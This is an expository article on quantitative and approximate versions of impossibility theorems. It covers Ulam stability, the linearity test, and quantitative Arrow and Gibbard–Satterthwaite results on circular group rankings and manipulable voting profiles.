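# Approximate and quantitative versions of impossibility theorems

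## What an impossibility theorem says, and how its requirements can be weakened

An impossibility theorem proves that nothing of a certain kind can meet every requirement on a list. The best-known example in social science is Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about rules that combine many voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one group ranking. It shows that every such rule either breaks one of a few mild-looking conditions or follows a single voter. The best-known example in computing is Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. There are also impossibility theorems in economics, logic, cryptography and statistics.

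These theorems concern exact requirements, but people often don't need to meet a requirement exactly. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch made this point in a 1989 survey, which the blog post *what good are impossibility results* quotes at length. She observed that engineers who learn their goal is provably impossible mostly carry on, not just out of obstinacy but because they "have some flexibility in their goals". How much that flexibility helps varies greatly from theorem to theorem.

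### The common form

Most impossibility theorems start from a class of candidate solutions, a set of inputs that each solution has to handle, and a list of requirements, most of which must hold for every input. In voting, an input is a profile, which is the list of all voters' rankings in one election. One of Arrow's requirements is that no profile produces a group ranking that runs in a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a. The conclusion is either that no solution meets all the requirements or that only degenerate ones do, such as dictators (voting rules whose outcome depends only on one fixed voter's ranking). Below, "the exact theorem" means a result of this kind, with no exceptions allowed.

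Requiring a condition to hold for every input is a strong requirement, so proving that it can't be met is a weak conclusion, because the condition might fail for only one input. A voter can rank three candidates in 6 ways, so 10 voters can produce $6^{10}$ = 60,466,176 different profiles. If a rule meets Arrow's other conditions and is not a dictator, the exact theorem guarantees only that at least one of those profiles gives a circular result. With 100 voters, it guarantees at least one profile in about $6.5 \times 10^{77}$. Mossel (2018), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, notes that if circular outcomes were that rare, one could argue that Arrow's theorem does not hold in practice. The exact proof does not establish whether they are that rare.

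Turing's result likewise rules out only a method that can decide, for every program, whether it stops. Richard Lipton's blog post *are impossibility proofs possible* (2009) points out that most programs people write are easy to check. For instance, a program whose only loops run a fixed number of times must stop. A Microsoft project called TERMINATOR had good success with harder cases.

### Ways of asking for less

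*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), a paper on impossibility results in physics, pictures a theorem's assumptions as the dials of a combination lock, which anyone who cannot open the lock is free to turn. Turning a dial often means swapping one requirement for a different one. The weakenings that matter here are usually gentler. They keep the requirement and let it fail by a small amount, the tolerance, which mathematicians usually write as ε (epsilon). What ε measures depends on the case:

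- A rule may fail on a small share of inputs, as when a voting method gives a circular ranking in one election in a thousand.
- A rule may leave a small gain or loss, so that a voter who lies about her preferences can profit, but only slightly.
- A procedure that uses random choices may err with small probability, whatever the input.
- A guarantee may hold only against an opponent with limited computing power, so that a cipher is breakable in principle but not in any feasible time.
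- A method may succeed only in the limit, making mistakes at every finite stage so long as they die away.
- An algorithm may return a nearly best answer, such as a delivery route at most 1% longer than the shortest.
- A yes-or-no notion may give way to degrees, as when probability stands in for truth.

Being correct on most inputs is a weaker guarantee than being correct with high probability on every input. A fixed rule that gets 1% of inputs wrong gets those inputs wrong every time, so an adversary who picks the input can always defeat it. A randomised procedure with a 1% chance of error on each input is right 99% of the time, whichever input the adversary picks.

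Weakening the requirements can affect the original limit in four ways. The limit may be robust, meaning that anything that nearly meets the requirements is close to one of the degenerate exact solutions, or that nothing nearly meets them. There may be a threshold, a tolerance below which the impossibility holds and above which it fails. The limit may become a trade-off, in which meeting one requirement more fully means meeting another less fully, by an amount that can be calculated. Or the weakening may be an escape, meaning that useful solutions exist and the original limit no longer applies.

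The distance between two functions on the same finite set of inputs is usually defined as the share of inputs on which they disagree. A function is ε-far from a class of functions if it differs from every member of the class on at least a share ε of all inputs. Mossel measures the distance between two voting rules as the probability that they give different results when voters choose their rankings at random. This distance therefore depends on an assumption about which profiles are likely.

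### Ulam's question, and why size matters

The general question behind approximate versions of these theorems is older than most of the theorems. *On the Stability of One-Dimensional Wave Equation* (Jung, 2013) recounts a 1940 talk to the mathematics club of the University of Wisconsin, in which Stanisław Ulam asked about maps between groups (a group is a set with an operation that behaves like addition or multiplication). Suppose a map $h$ nearly respects the operation, so that $h(xy)$ is always within δ of $h(x)h(y)$. If δ is small enough, is there a map that respects the operation exactly and stays within ε of $h$ everywhere? *On the Ulam Problem for Euler Quadratic Mappings* (Rassias) reports that Ulam also asked more broadly when one can change a theorem's hypotheses a little and still have its conclusion, at least approximately.

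D. H. Hyers gave the first answer a year later, for functions that satisfy $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and whose inputs and outputs are vectors in Banach spaces. Setting $y = x$ shows that $f(2x)/2$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $f(x)$. Doubling again shows that $f(4x)/4$ is within $\varepsilon/4$ of $f(2x)/2$, and so on. These differences add up to at most $\varepsilon$, so the sequence converges to a limit within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$. After $k$ doublings, the function $f(2^k x)/2^k$ satisfies the equation with an error of at most $\varepsilon/2^k$, so the limit satisfies it exactly.

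If the size of the problem is fixed, there is a general reason to expect that candidates that nearly meet the requirements are close to exact solutions. Suppose the candidates form a closed and bounded set described by finitely many numbers, and the amount by which a candidate breaks the requirements varies continuously. If the claim were false, then for some ε there would be candidates breaking the requirements by less than 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, all at distance at least ε from every exact solution. By compactness, some subsequence of them would converge. By continuity, its limit would break the requirements by zero and so be an exact solution, yet it would also be at distance at least ε from every exact solution, a contradiction. If there are no exact solutions, the same reasoning shows that there is a positive tolerance within which no candidate meets the requirements. Anderson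 (1986), in *"Almost" implies "near"*, proved a general principle of this kind for properties expressible in a certain formal language, with applications to fixed points, market equilibria and differential equations.

For a problem of fixed size, a small enough tolerance often changes nothing. If 10 voters each pick one of the 6 rankings of three candidates at random, all 60,466,176 profiles are equally likely. A rule whose permitted share of failures is below 1 in 60,466,176 is therefore not allowed to fail on any profile.

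However, the compactness argument gives no value for the tolerance, which may shrink towards zero as the problem grows. The useful question is therefore how the tolerance must scale with the problem's size.

A map that nearly satisfies a requirement can be far from every map that satisfies it exactly. For example, one map takes each hour from 0 to 99 on a 100-hour clock to the same number on a 101-hour clock. Adding two times before applying the map gives the same result as adding them afterward, to within one hour. But the only map from the first clock to the second that preserves addition exactly sends every hour to 0, because 100 and 101 have no common factor. The first map sends hour 50 almost half a turn away from 0. With bigger clocks, one hour is a smaller part of the circle, so the error shrinks, but the distance to the nearest exact solution does not. *Corona Rigidity* (2022) gives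 near-solutions of this kind with an error of $2\pi/(2n+1)$.

Two $n \times n$ matrices commute if $AB = BA$. Whether a pair that nearly commutes must be near a pair that does depends on the type of matrix and on how distance is measured. Early bounds worsened as $n$ grew. *On Hastings' approach to Lin's Theorem for Almost Commuting Matrices* (2020) cites a 1990 result by Szarek in which the permitted error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. In 1995, Lin removed the dependence on $n$ for pairs of self-adjoint matrices (the complex counterpart of symmetric ones). This dependence cannot be removed for unitary matrices, which preserve lengths. *Constructing Nearby Commuting Matrices for Ogata's Theorem on Macroscopic Observables* (2024) recounts that in 1983 Voiculescu found unitary pairs that fail to commute by only about $2\pi/n$ but have no commuting unitary pair nearby. These results measure the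 size of a matrix by the most it can stretch any vector. If size is measured by a kind of average stretch instead, nearly commuting unitary pairs must also be near commuting ones, according to the survey of earlier work in *Quantitative Tsirelson's Theorems via Approximate Schur's Lemma and Probabilistic Stampfli's Theorems* (2025).

### A worked example: the linearity test

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld studied a case of Ulam's question in which the size of an error plays no role. Let $f$ take a string of $n$ bits and return one bit. Bits add without carrying, so $1 + 1 = 0$, and strings add place by place. The function is linear if $f(x) + f(y) = f(x+y)$ for every pair of strings. The linear functions are exactly the parities, where each parity has a fixed set $S$ of places and returns 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those places, and 0 otherwise.

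The test picks $x$ and $y$ at random and checks the equation for that pair. A linear function always passes. By the theorem, if $f$ passes for a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of pairs, then some linear function agrees with $f$ on at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs.

For example, let $f$ be AND on two bits, which returns 1 only for the string 11. The equation fails for 6 of the 16 pairs, a rate of 3/8. The linear function that always returns 0 disagrees with AND on one input in four, and no linear function is closer. The distance is therefore 1/4, which is below 3/8, as the theorem requires.

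The proof for exactly linear functions fails when the equation holds only for most pairs. It reconstructs the other values of $f$ by adding its values on the $n$ strings that contain a single 1. Those are a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ strings, so corrupting $f$ on all of them would leave the equation true for nearly every pair, but the reconstruction would produce the wrong parity.

*Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) presents a proof by Bellare and colleagues that avoids the problem by treating all inputs alike. The proof replaces the outputs 0 and 1 of $f$ by $+1$ and $-1$, giving a function $F$. For each $S$, let $\chi_S$ be the parity on $S$, written in the same way, and let $c_S$ be the average of $F(x)\chi_S(x)$ over all inputs. Agreements count $+1$ and disagreements $-1$, so $c_S = 1 - 2d_S$, where $d_S$ is the distance from $f$ to that parity. The proof relies mainly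 on two standard facts, that $F$ is the sum of all the $c_S\chi_S$ and that the squares of the $c_S$ add up to 1.

A pair passes when $F(x)F(y)F(x+y) = 1$ and fails when the product is $-1$. If a share ε of pairs fails, the product therefore averages $1 - 2\varepsilon$. Now write each $F$ as its sum of parities and multiply out. Every term that mixes different parities averages to zero, and what remains is the sum of the cubes:

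$$1 - 2\varepsilon = \sum_S c_S^3 \le \max_S c_S \cdot \sum_S c_S^2 = \max_S c_S.$$

So some parity has $1 - 2d_S \ge 1 - 2\varepsilon$, which means $d_S \le \varepsilon$.

The bound does not depend on $n$. The theorem guarantees that a function ε-far from linear violates the linearity condition for at least a share ε of the $4^n$ pairs, whereas elementary reasoning guarantees only that a non-linear function violates it for at least one. Tim Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), describe this as a global violation that forces many local ones. A quantitative impossibility theorem also needs a step from a global violation to many local ones.

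The nearby linear function is also easy to evaluate. To find its value at any $x$, one can pick a random $y$ and compute $f(y) + f(x+y)$. Both $y$ and $x+y$ are uniformly random, so $f$ is wrong at each with probability at most ε, and the sum is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$. This holds for every $x$, including those where $f$ itself is wrong. The method turns a function that is wrong on some inputs into a procedure with a small probability of error on every input, though not every problem allows this conversion.

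### From linear functions to impossibility theorems

Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, proved one theorem that covers both the linearity test and the circular rankings of Arrow's theorem. They replace the addition law with any fixed relation among several bits, give the functions random inputs that satisfy the relation in every place, and ask whether the outputs satisfy it too. For every ε there is a δ, the same for all $n$, such that functions whose outputs satisfy the relation with probability at least $1 - \delta$ are within ε of functions whose outputs always do. The guarantee can be very weak, because the δ from their general proof shrinks like the reciprocal of a tower of exponentials as ε decreases.

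The theorem must also define exact solutions carefully. One example is the relation "the third bit is the NAND of the first two", where NAND returns 0 only if both bits are 1. If the same function must be used in all three positions, the only exact solutions are dictators, which copy one fixed bit of the input. But suppose a function returns the AND of its first two bits when at most 60% of the input bits are 1s, and their OR otherwise. Random strings are about half 1s, and the NAND of two random strings is about three quarters 1s, so on long strings the function almost always acts as AND in the first two positions and as OR in the third. That combination satisfies the relation, yet the function is not close to any dictator. Alekseev and Filmus get their result by allowing a different function in each position, which makes the AND–AND–OR combination an exact solution.

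A requirement can also become too weak once we measure failure by the share of inputs on which it occurs. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026) considers a group that sorts objects into categories, with no category left empty, by a rule that decides each object separately. Maniquet and Mongin had shown that, with three or more categories and at least as many objects as categories, such a rule is a dictatorship if it follows every unanimous opinion. Suppose that a category may now be empty on rare occasions. Then the group can follow unanimous opinions where they occur and otherwise put object 1 in category 1, object 2 in category 2, and so on, with any left over going in the last category. Unanimity hardly ever occurs among many independent voters, so this rule almost never leaves a category empty, but it also ignores nearly everything the voters report. Filmus therefore replaces the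 unanimity condition with a requirement that the rule for each object be ε-far from constant. Then, for small enough ε, a rule that leaves a category empty rarely enough is close to a dictatorship, up to a relabelling of the categories, and the threshold for "rarely enough" does not depend on the number of voters.

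## Group rankings that may be circular in a few elections: quantitative Arrow theorems

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described how a majority's preferences can run in a circle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates in the order a, b, c, a second ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three voters prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) mentions a real example, circular preferences among Danish voters over three candidates for Prime Minister.

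### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether some rule other than majority could avoid the problem. His theorem covers every rule that takes the voters' rankings and returns a group preference between each pair of candidates. It has three conditions:

- Transitivity: the group's preferences never run in a circle, so they always form a ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's preference between two candidates depends only on how each voter orders those two.
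- Unanimity: if every voter prefers a to b, so does the group.

With three or more candidates, only dictators meet all three conditions. Majority voting on each pair can produce circles, though it meets the other two conditions. A points system, with two points for a first place and one for a second, avoids circles but violates independence, because a voter who moves c between a and b changes the point gap between a and b.

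Independence means that three separate rules, $f$, $g$ and $h$, settle the three contests. Let $x_i$ be $+1$ if voter $i$ prefers a to b and $-1$ otherwise. Define $y_i$ in the same way for whether she prefers b to c, and $z_i$ for whether she prefers c to a. The group prefers a to b if $f(x) = +1$, b to c if $g(y) = +1$, and c to a if $h(z) = +1$. Because the three questions form a cycle, a voter's answers give a ranking exactly when they are not all equal, and the same is true of the group's answers.

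A voter is pivotal for $f$ if, for some choice of the other votes, changing her vote changes the result. *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel 2018) gives a short proof built on a result of Salvador Barberà: if voter 1 is pivotal for $f$ and voter 2 is pivotal for $g$, then some profile produces a circle. To find it, fix everyone else's $x$ votes so that voter 1 decides $f$, and everyone else's $y$ votes so that voter 2 decides $g$. Set $z_1 = -y_1$, and set $z_i = -x_i$ for all other voters. Then no voter has three equal answers, whatever $x_1$ and $y_2$ are. Choose $x_1$ so that $f(x) = h(z)$, and $y_2$ so that $g(y) = h(z)$. All three results are then equal, so the group ranking is circular.

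Under unanimity, each of the three rules can produce either outcome, so each has at least one pivotal voter. If the group ranking is never circular, all the pivotal voters must be the same person, who is then a dictator.

Dropping unanimity allows a few more rules. For three candidates, the rule either copies or reverses one voter's ranking, or it always puts the same candidate first (or last) and ranks the other two in any way. For more candidates, Mossel shows that the candidates fall into tiers whose order never changes. Each tier of three or more has a dictator, and a tier of two can have any rule. An approximate version of the theorem has to allow for all these degenerate rules.

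### How often majority rule gives a circle

A rule may now give circular results in a small share δ of elections. Most work in this area measures that share under impartial culture, the assumption that each voter picks a ranking uniformly at random and independently of the others.

With three voters there are 216 profiles. Majority rule gives a circle in 12 of them, or 5.6%. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud worked out the figure for large electorates in 1952, and Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, gives a short derivation. If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, then $(1 + uv + vw + wu)/4$ equals 1 when all three agree and 0 otherwise. Writing $m$ for majority rule and $\mathbf{E}$ for the average over random votes, the probability of a circle is therefore

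$$\tfrac14\bigl(1 + 3\,\mathbf{E}[m(x)m(y)]\bigr).$$

In two of the six rankings $x_i = y_i$, and they differ in the other four, so $x_i y_i$ averages $-1/3$. In a large electorate, the margins in the two contests behave like two normal variables with correlation $-1/3$, which have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(-1/3)/\pi$, about 0.608. The average of $m(x)m(y)$ is then about $-0.216$, and the probability of a circle is about 8.8% and does not fall towards zero as more people vote.

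The group ranking is more likely to be circular when there are more candidates. In large electorates, the chance that one of $k$ candidates beats all the others falls roughly like $1/k$. Mossel shows that the chance of a complete ranking falls much faster, like $\exp(-ck^{5/3})$ for some constant $c$. This is far smaller than the estimate of about $1/k!$ that comes from multiplying the chance of a winner among all $k$ candidates by the chance of a winner among the rest, and so on.

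### Kalai's proof for rules that treat candidates alike

In 2002 Gil Kalai showed that, among rules that treat all candidates alike, only those close to a dictatorship can produce circular group rankings at a rate near zero. O'Donnell presents a version of the proof that uses the same tools as the linearity test.

Since the rule treats candidates alike, the same function $f$ decides all three contests. As in that test, $f$ is a sum of terms $c_S\chi_S$, where $S$ is a set of voters, $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of their votes, and the squares of the coefficients $c_S$ add up to 1.

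The calculation for majority works for any $f$, so the probability of avoiding a circle is $\frac34 - \frac34\mathbf{E}[f(x)f(y)]$. Now write $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ as sums and multiply out. Terms with two different sets average to zero, because some voter appears in only one of them and her vote there is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. A term with the same set $S$ twice averages $c_S^2$ times one factor of $-1/3$ for each voter in $S$. With $|S|$ for the number of voters in $S$, this gives

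$$P(\text{no circle}) = \frac34 - \frac34\sum_S \left(-\frac13\right)^{|S|} c_S^2.$$

Let $W$ be the sum of $c_S^2$ over the sets with just one voter. These sets add $W/4$ to the probability. Sets of even size lower it or leave it unchanged. Sets of three add $1/36$ of their weight, and larger odd sets add less. All the sets other than single voters have total weight $1 - W$, so

$$P(\text{no circle}) \le \frac34 + \frac{W}{4} + \frac{1-W}{36} = \frac79 + \frac29 W.$$

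If circles have probability at most δ, then $W \ge 1 - 4.5\delta$.

Three-voter majority provides a check on the bound. It equals $\frac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) - \frac12 x_1x_2x_3$, so $W = 3/4$ and the bound is 17/18. This is exactly the fraction of profiles that avoid a circular ranking, since 12 of the 216 profiles produce one.

When δ is zero, $W$ must be 1, so $f(x)$ is a sum of terms $c_i x_i$. Changing voter $i$'s vote changes this sum by $2|c_i|$, but $f$ only takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, so each $c_i$ is 0, 1 or $-1$. Since the squares of the $c_i$ add up to 1, exactly one is non-zero, which gives Arrow's theorem for this class of rules.

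When δ is positive, the proof needs a theorem by Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor. They proved that if $W \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, then $f$ agrees with one voter, or with the opposite of one voter, except on a share of inputs that is at most a constant multiple of ε. The theorem has to rule out weight spread thinly over many voters. For example, $(x_1 + \dots + x_n)/\sqrt n$ has all its weight on single voters, but its values follow a bell curve, and a function whose only values are $+1$ and $-1$ can't come close to behaving this way. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (2014) gives the resulting version of Arrow's theorem, in which a rule with circles in at most a share δ of elections matches a dictator or reversed dictator on all but $O(\delta)$ of inputs, meaning at most a fixed multiple of δ.

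The inequality also gives a numerical bound for rules that give every voter the same role, since all their single-voter coefficients are equal. These coefficients add up to the average of $f(x)(x_1 + \dots + x_n)$, which can't exceed the average size of $x_1 + \dots + x_n$, about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. So $W$ is at most about $2/\pi$, or 0.64, and circles occur in at least about 8.1% of large elections. Majority rule produces circles in 8.8%, which is close to that bound. A later theorem by Mossel, O'Donnell and Krzysztof Oleszkiewicz implies that, in the limit, no rule does better than majority if each contest is even and no single voter has much influence.

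### Rules that favour some candidates

Kalai's theorem requires each candidate to win each contest exactly half the time. Many real rules don't meet this condition, such as those that require a large majority to replace the status quo. A lopsided rule can almost always avoid circular rankings without a dictator by putting the same candidate first nearly every time.

Mossel proved a version that covers these rules, for any number $k$ of candidates. Suppose independence holds exactly and circles have probability below

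$$\delta = \exp(-C/\varepsilon^{21}),$$

where $C$ is a fixed positive constant. Then the rule gives the same result as one of the degenerate rules on all but a share $k^2\varepsilon$ of profiles. The number of voters doesn't appear in the bound, so Arrow's limit is robust under impartial culture.

The main new step makes Barberà's argument quantitative. A voter's influence on a contest is the chance that she is pivotal when everyone else votes at random. Suppose voter $i$ has influence above ε on a against b, and a different voter $j$ has influence above ε on b against c. The argument works only if both are pivotal in the same election. Because the two contests are correlated, these events could rarely coincide, but an inequality known as reverse hypercontractivity shows that they do so with probability at least a fixed power of ε. When they do, there is a probability of at least 1/36 that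 the two voters hold rankings that make the group ranking circular.

In the remaining cases, at most one voter has a large influence on more than one contest. If no voter does, Mossel replaces the votes with bell-curve variables, much as in the calculation for majority. If one voter does, he considers each of her six possible rankings separately and finds that either circular group rankings are reasonably common or she is nearly a dictator.

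This bound is very weak in practice. For ε = 0.1, $1/\varepsilon^{21}$ is $10^{21}$, so if $C$ were 1, the bound would improve on the exact theorem's one profile in $6^n$ only with more than $5 \times 10^{20}$ voters. Mossel expected that δ could be a fixed power of ε, and Keller (2018) proved this in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. In Keller's result, the rule is within ε of a degenerate one if circular rankings have probability at most $C(\varepsilon/k^2)^3$, for another constant $C$.

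For a fixed number of candidates, Keller also showed that the cube is the right power, up to logarithmic factors. His example can be set up with three candidates, a, b and c. The rule always places b above a. It places b above c unless c leads b among the voters by a margin so large that it occurs with probability only ε. It places c above a unless a leads c by at least that margin. The result is nearly always b, c, a, and a circle occurs only when both exceptions happen at once. If the exceptions were independent, this would have probability $\varepsilon^2$. But voters who prefer c to b are less likely than others to prefer a to c, so the probability is only about $\varepsilon^3$. With ε at 1%, circles occur roughly once in a million elections, even though the rule differs from the nearest degenerate rule about once in a hundred.

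This isn't much of a way around Arrow's theorem, since the rule gives almost the same ranking every time. Keller proved a stronger bound for rules in which each pairwise rule is ε-far from both constant rules and dictators. The probability of a circular ranking is then at least a constant times a power of ε, and that power approaches 9/8 as ε shrinks. This is nearly as good as Kalai's linear bound, but Keller relies on Mossel's theorem for larger ε, so his constants are tiny too. For an actual voting rule, a direct calculation like the one that gave 8.1% is much more informative.

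### Loosening independence, and other kinds of group decision

These results let transitivity fail occasionally but keep independence exact. According to Filmus, Dvir Falik and Friedgut instead loosened independence, requiring only that the group come close to deciding each pair separately, and also obtained an approximate version of Arrow's theorem.

Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, extended Mossel's list of degenerate rules from rankings to other problems in which a group answers several linked yes-or-no questions, and formalised the main results in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer. In his 2026 paper on classification, Filmus also considers a group that sorts objects into clusters by deciding, for each pair, whether the two belong together. The answers are inconsistent if, say, objects 1 and 2 belong together and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3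 don't. He shows that if inconsistent results are rare enough, and no pair is almost always kept apart, the rule is close to an oligarchy, in which two objects go together only if everyone in a fixed set of voters agrees.

An oligarchy is less objectionable than a dictatorship, since it can have more than one member. But if voters judge independently, the members of a large oligarchy will rarely all agree, so a rule that puts objects together reasonably often must be close to one with a small oligarchy.

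### When votes are not uniform or independent

Real votes don't look like impartial culture, which is a limitation of these results. Mossel's theorem partly addresses this, because it also holds if voters choose their rankings independently from any distribution in which every ranking has positive probability and is as likely as its reverse. The power 21 then becomes $3 + 1/(2\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha$ is the probability of the rarest ranking. Under impartial culture, $\alpha$ is 1/6, which gives 21. If the rarest ranking has probability 1%, the power is 5,003.

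Later work extended the theorem to independent votes from any distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. Under some of these distributions, a rule can satisfy the theorem's conclusion without being flawed. Suppose 40% of voters are expected to choose the order a, b, c, and 12% each of the other five orders. Then 64% are expected to prefer a to b, 64% b to c, and 64% a to c. In a large electorate, majority rule almost always returns a, b, c, so its rankings are almost never circular. This is consistent with the theorem because, under this distribution, majority rule is close to the constant rule that always returns a, b, c. The result is nearly constant only because the voters' preferences are so predictable, and it would change if their preferences did.

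Koehler and Mossel drop the assumption of independence, which they consider problematic because people influence each other directly and through the media and polls. They use a model from statistical physics in which disagreement makes a profile less likely. Let $d_{ij}$ be the number of pairs of candidates that voters $i$ and $j$ order differently. The probability of a profile is proportional to

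$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\Bigr),$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly voters pull each other towards agreement. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives impartial culture. For any $\beta$, each individual voter is still equally likely to hold any of the rankings, so the model doesn't favour any candidate in advance.

For three candidates, there is a threshold at $\beta = 3/4$. Below it, a quantitative Arrow theorem holds: any rule that satisfies independence and isn't close to a degenerate rule gives circles with a probability that stays above zero however many people vote. For majority rule in large electorates, Koehler and Mossel find that this probability is

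$$1 - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{3}{4\beta - 9}\right).$$

It is 8.8% at $\beta = 0$ and 3.9% at $\beta = 1/2$, and it approaches zero as $\beta$ approaches $3/4$. Above the threshold, the chance that majority rule gives a circle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

Unlike the example with a popular ranking, this is a genuine escape from Arrow's theorem. Majority rule satisfies independence and unanimity, and no ranking is more likely to win than any other. The result also isn't close to any single voter's ranking, unless $\beta$ is so large that nearly everyone votes alike. The theorem doesn't provide an estimate of $\beta$ for any real electorate. For $k$ candidates, Koehler and Mossel prove a quantitative Arrow theorem when $\beta$ is below $1/(k-1)$ and conjecture that the model's threshold is $3/(k+1)$.

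The escape also depends on who influences whom. In a second model, voters come in pairs, and each voter is influenced only by her partner. As this influence gets stronger, the chance of a circular ranking under majority rule falls from 8.8% to about 7.1%, then rises back to 8.8%. It rises because partners who always agree act like a single voter, which leaves half as many voters, all voting independently. In this model a quantitative Arrow theorem holds at every finite strength of influence.

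## How often a voter can gain by misreporting: quantitative Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems

Arrow's theorem assumes that voters report their real rankings. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) examined whether a voting rule can ensure that no voter has a reason to misreport. They studied rules that take a profile and return a single winner instead of a group ranking.

Suppose 100 voters use plurality, in which the candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Candidates a and b have 45 first places each, and c has 10. A voter whose true ranking is c, b, a gets her last choice, a, if she votes honestly. If she puts b first instead, b wins by 46 to 45. A profile is manipulable if some voter could submit a different ranking, with all other ballots unchanged, and get a winner she prefers according to her true ranking. A rule with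 no manipulable profiles is strategy-proof.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if at least three candidates can win under a rule, the rule either has a manipulable profile or is a dictatorship. Some strategy-proof rules choose one fixed voter's favourite from a fixed list of candidates. Under the others, such as majority voting between two candidates, only two candidates can win, and a voter who moves one of them up never causes that candidate to lose.

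Like Arrow's theorem, this one guarantees only a single bad profile, out of about $10^{138}$ when there are 100 voters and four candidates.

### Making a profitable lie hard to find

A voter who could gain by misreporting still has to find a ranking that helps her. With $k$ candidates, she can submit any of $k!$ rankings, which is 24 for four candidates and about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ for twenty. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, suggested that the difficulty of finding such a ranking could protect elections in practice.

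For many familiar voting rules, a voter who knows everyone else's ballot can use a simple procedure from Bartholdi and colleagues to look for a ballot that elects a particular candidate. She puts that candidate first, then fills each lower place with any remaining candidate who can go there without overtaking her choice. If nobody fits at some point, no ballot would elect her choice. The procedure works for plurality and for the Borda count, which gives $k-1$ points for a first place, $k-2$ for a second and so on down to zero. It also works for Copeland's method, which elects the candidate with the best record of wins and losses in head-to-head contests.

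Filling in a ballot one place at a time fails for a variant called second-order Copeland, which chess federations have used, with small changes, to break ties. Among tied candidates, the winner is the one whose defeated opponents have the highest total score. Ranking a candidate higher can therefore help the rivals who beat that candidate. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether any ballot would elect a given candidate is NP-complete under this rule. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved a similar result for the single transferable vote.

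However, NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on some profiles, but one could still succeed on nearly all of them. To judge how well computational hardness protects against manipulation, one needs to know how common manipulable profiles are and how often a simple search finds a beneficial misreport.

### Three candidates

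Friedgut, Kalai and Noam Nisan obtained the first general bound in 2008. The full version, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, added Nathan Keller as an author. They also assume impartial culture, and they consider a very crude attack, in which a random voter replaces her ranking with a random one. If the rule is ε-far from every dictatorship and from every rule with only two possible winners, the attack succeeds with probability at least

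$$\frac{C\varepsilon^6}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of voters and $C$ is a fixed positive constant. If the rule is also neutral, meaning that it treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to $C'\varepsilon^2/n$.

The proof turns a rarely manipulable rule into a near-counterexample to Arrow's theorem. Let $s$ be the sum, over all voters, of the probability that a voter gains from a random misreport. Friedgut and colleagues compare a random profile with a second one in which every voter keeps her order of a and b but moves c to a random place. They show that the rule elects a in the first profile and b in the second with probability at most $6s$. This is because moving c in a single ballot rarely matters if misreporting rarely helps. If a voter lowers c and a stops winning, then either she gains by the change, or a voter with the new ranking would gain by reversing it.

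Next they build a rule for group rankings. The group prefers a to b if, among all profiles with the same individual preferences between a and b, the original rule elects a more often than b. This rule satisfies Arrow's independence condition by construction. The group ranking can be circular only if the original winner is the less common outcome for some pair, which has probability at most $3\sqrt{6s}$. The square root appears because the first step compares two random profiles, and they mismatch with probability at least the square of the probability that a single profile has the less common outcome.

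The new rule is about as far from the degenerate rules as the original, so Keller's version of Arrow's theorem applies. By that theorem, the probability of a cycle is at least a constant times $\varepsilon^3$, and squaring this gives the $\varepsilon^6$. For neutral rules, Kalai's bound is a constant times $\varepsilon$, which gives $\varepsilon^2$. The constant $C$ is extremely small because Keller's is, but $C'$ is reasonable.

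None of this threatens the hardness defence, since with three candidates a voter can simply try the other five rankings.

### Four or more candidates

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, dealt with larger numbers of candidates. They proved that if a neutral rule with $k \ge 4$ candidates is ε-far from every dictatorship, the share of manipulable profiles is at least

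$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{10^4\, n^3 k^{30}}.$$

Their proof treats the profiles as vertices of a graph, with two joined if they differ in one voter's ranking. The rule divides the graph into $k$ regions, one for each winner. Every manipulable profile is on a border between regions, because a voter can gain by misreporting only if doing so changes the winner. But a border between two regions may contain no manipulable profiles. In a majority vote between a and b, for instance, a voter can often change the winner, but only to the candidate she likes less.

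Places where three regions meet, by contrast, can yield manipulable profiles. Suppose the profiles in a neighbouring group differ only in the rankings of two voters, both voters affect the result, and each of three candidates wins at some profile in the group. Fixing everyone else's ballot leaves an election with two voters and at least three possible winners. By the exact theorem, this election has a manipulable profile, which is also manipulable in the full election once the fixed ballots are added.

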